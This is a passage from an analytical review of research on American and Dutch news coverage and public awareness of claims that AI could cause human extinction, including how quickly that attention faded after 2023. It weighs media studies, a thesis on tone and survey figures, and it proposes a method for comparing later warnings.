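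*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, sorts articles from six countries over the same 34 months using the categories of a risk database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 20 percent of the American articles fell under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". That category is much wider than existential risk and includes unreliable products, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 6.7 percent for North America. Within the category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about weaknesses such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning ones concentrated on loss of control and the annihilation of humanity. The proportion of the 20 percent that concerned extinction is unknown.

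### Seven years of tone in American news

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna (Paluch, 2026), covers a longer period. Paluch analyzed 14,752 articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" from 14 American outlets, using software that counts words from fixed lists. One list gives a score for positive or negative tone. Others pick out hopeful and fearful language about the future, and Paluch subtracted the fearful score from the hopeful one.

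The articles became slightly more negative in tone, by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, while their language about the future became more hopeful by about the same amount. Over seven years, each change adds up to roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Centrist outlets accounted for most of the rise in hopeful language, while the shift towards a negative tone was similar across the political spectrum. Paluch suggests that journalists came to see AI as both a matter for regulation and an opportunity.

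If warnings of extinction had come to dominate American news about AI and stayed there, language about the future might have become more fearful. Paluch's result is fairly weak evidence against a large lasting effect, because it comes from a straight line fitted to seven years, and a sharp three-month rise in fearful language would hardly change its slope. The word lists also cover every kind of fear, including fears about jobs, so a shift from one fear to another would not change the score.

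Paluch looked for short-term changes around OpenAI's product releases. The last window covers the 30 days before and after ChatGPT's launch and ends three months before the pause letter. Paluch found no reliable overall change in tone or in language about the future in that window. Someone could repeat the analysis with the three events of 2023, but the extinction statement came within 30 days of Hinton's departure, so each event would fall in the other's 30-day window. Two-week windows would avoid this.

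Because the articles were found by searching for "artificial intelligence", they would be an unreliable measure of the volume of coverage. Paluch points out that journalists increasingly wrote "ChatGPT" or "generative AI", and the search would miss articles that used only those terms. Many articles on the extinction statement probably spelled out "artificial intelligence" at least once, but the statement itself says only "AI". If journalists gradually stopped spelling it out, the count would fall even if coverage didn't, and the estimated half-life would be too short.

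### A critic's account of a peak and a fall

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who had complained that reporters ignored the money behind the warnings, wrote in *2024*, her Techdirt review of the year, that "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down". Her evidence is political. The European Union's AI Act came to seem a mistake even to its lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, who said its reach had ended up too broad. California's governor vetoed SB-1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for certain harms from AI and that groups worried about extinction had supported. Weiss-Blatt also thought Donald Trump's choices for his incoming administration were less inclined to listen to such groups.

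She gives no count of articles. She places the peak in 2024, when campaigners were asking for a 20-year pause instead of six months, and the backlash after that, so her account doesn't describe a fall in coverage after June 2023. She had also predicted the backlash in her review of 2023 on the same site, which gave her a reason to find one. Even so, she ends cautiously, writing that the cycle has not yet reached its "reckoning".

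Newspapers did not necessarily write less about extinction in 2024, even if the campaigners lost political ground that year. A fight over a bill produces articles about the reasons for it, and a report on the SB-1047 veto would often count as an existential-risk story if it explained why the bill's supporters feared AI. A political defeat could therefore increase coverage for a few weeks.

The Dutch results come closest to giving her account quantitative support, since attention to ChatGPT fell and critical sentences became rarer. But they stop in October 2023, before the year she describes. Allaham and colleagues' data cover most of 2024 but don't separate it from the previous two years.

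### Awareness outside the news

Surveys measured what people remembered rather than what newspapers printed. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to make the public aware of such risks, asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next century, without mentioning AI. About 6.9 percent named AI in December 2022, and 12.3 percent did in April 2023, soon after the pause letter. The Observatory called this "a growth of 178 percent", but the later figure is 178 percent of the earlier one, an increase of 78 percent.

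The April figure comes from 350 people, about 43 of whom named AI. They were paid volunteers on Prolific, a website for recruiting survey participants, so they may spend more time online than most people and hear more about AI. The Observatory attributed the increase to news coverage after ChatGPT's release, and over 80 percent of respondents had heard of the chatbot. Some may have been remembering the letter, but the survey could not separate its effect from that of the ChatGPT coverage.

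Awareness then kept rising. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a later survey of 300 people, in which "robots" and "computers" counted as AI but "technology" did not. The rise from 12 to 24 percent is too large for sampling error to explain.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the claim came and went within a few weeks. Coverage could still have fallen steeply, because people can remember a warning long after newspapers stop printing it, and can also hear it from podcasts or friends. Awareness might also rise because people who use increasingly capable chatbots reach the idea by themselves.

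In the Netherlands, Dubèl and colleagues asked a panel whether ChatGPT would make society worse or better, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 3.58 in January and February 2023 to 3.32 in March and April, then recovered to 3.54 by July and August. This pattern is consistent with a short-lived news effect around the time of the pause letter. The dip was small, though, and the group answering changed between waves, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT got the question and their number grew each time. When the researchers linked respondents' answers to the newspapers they usually read, they found no effect of negative coverage on opinion.

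### Comparing 2023 with later warnings

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" would make good comparisons, but none of the collections described here covers either date. Paluch's runs the longest and stops at the end of 2024.

A fair comparison would use the same outlets for all the warnings and count the stories in the seven days after each one, along with all AI stories in those days. Raw totals would favour whichever year had more AI news. The baseline should come from the weeks just before each warning, since coverage may never have returned to its level of early 2023. Half-lives would be easier to compare than totals, because a larger group of outlets might multiply every count by the same factor, which would leave the half-life unchanged.

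Choosing the search terms would take more care than the arithmetic. A search for "extinction" would find most reports on the 2023 statement, but it could miss full reports on a letter about pace or a statement about superintelligence, because journalists can cover those without using the word. The missing articles would look like a decline in interest. Reading a random sample of each week's AI articles and marking those that say, in any words, that AI could end humanity would avoid the problem, but it would take a few days.
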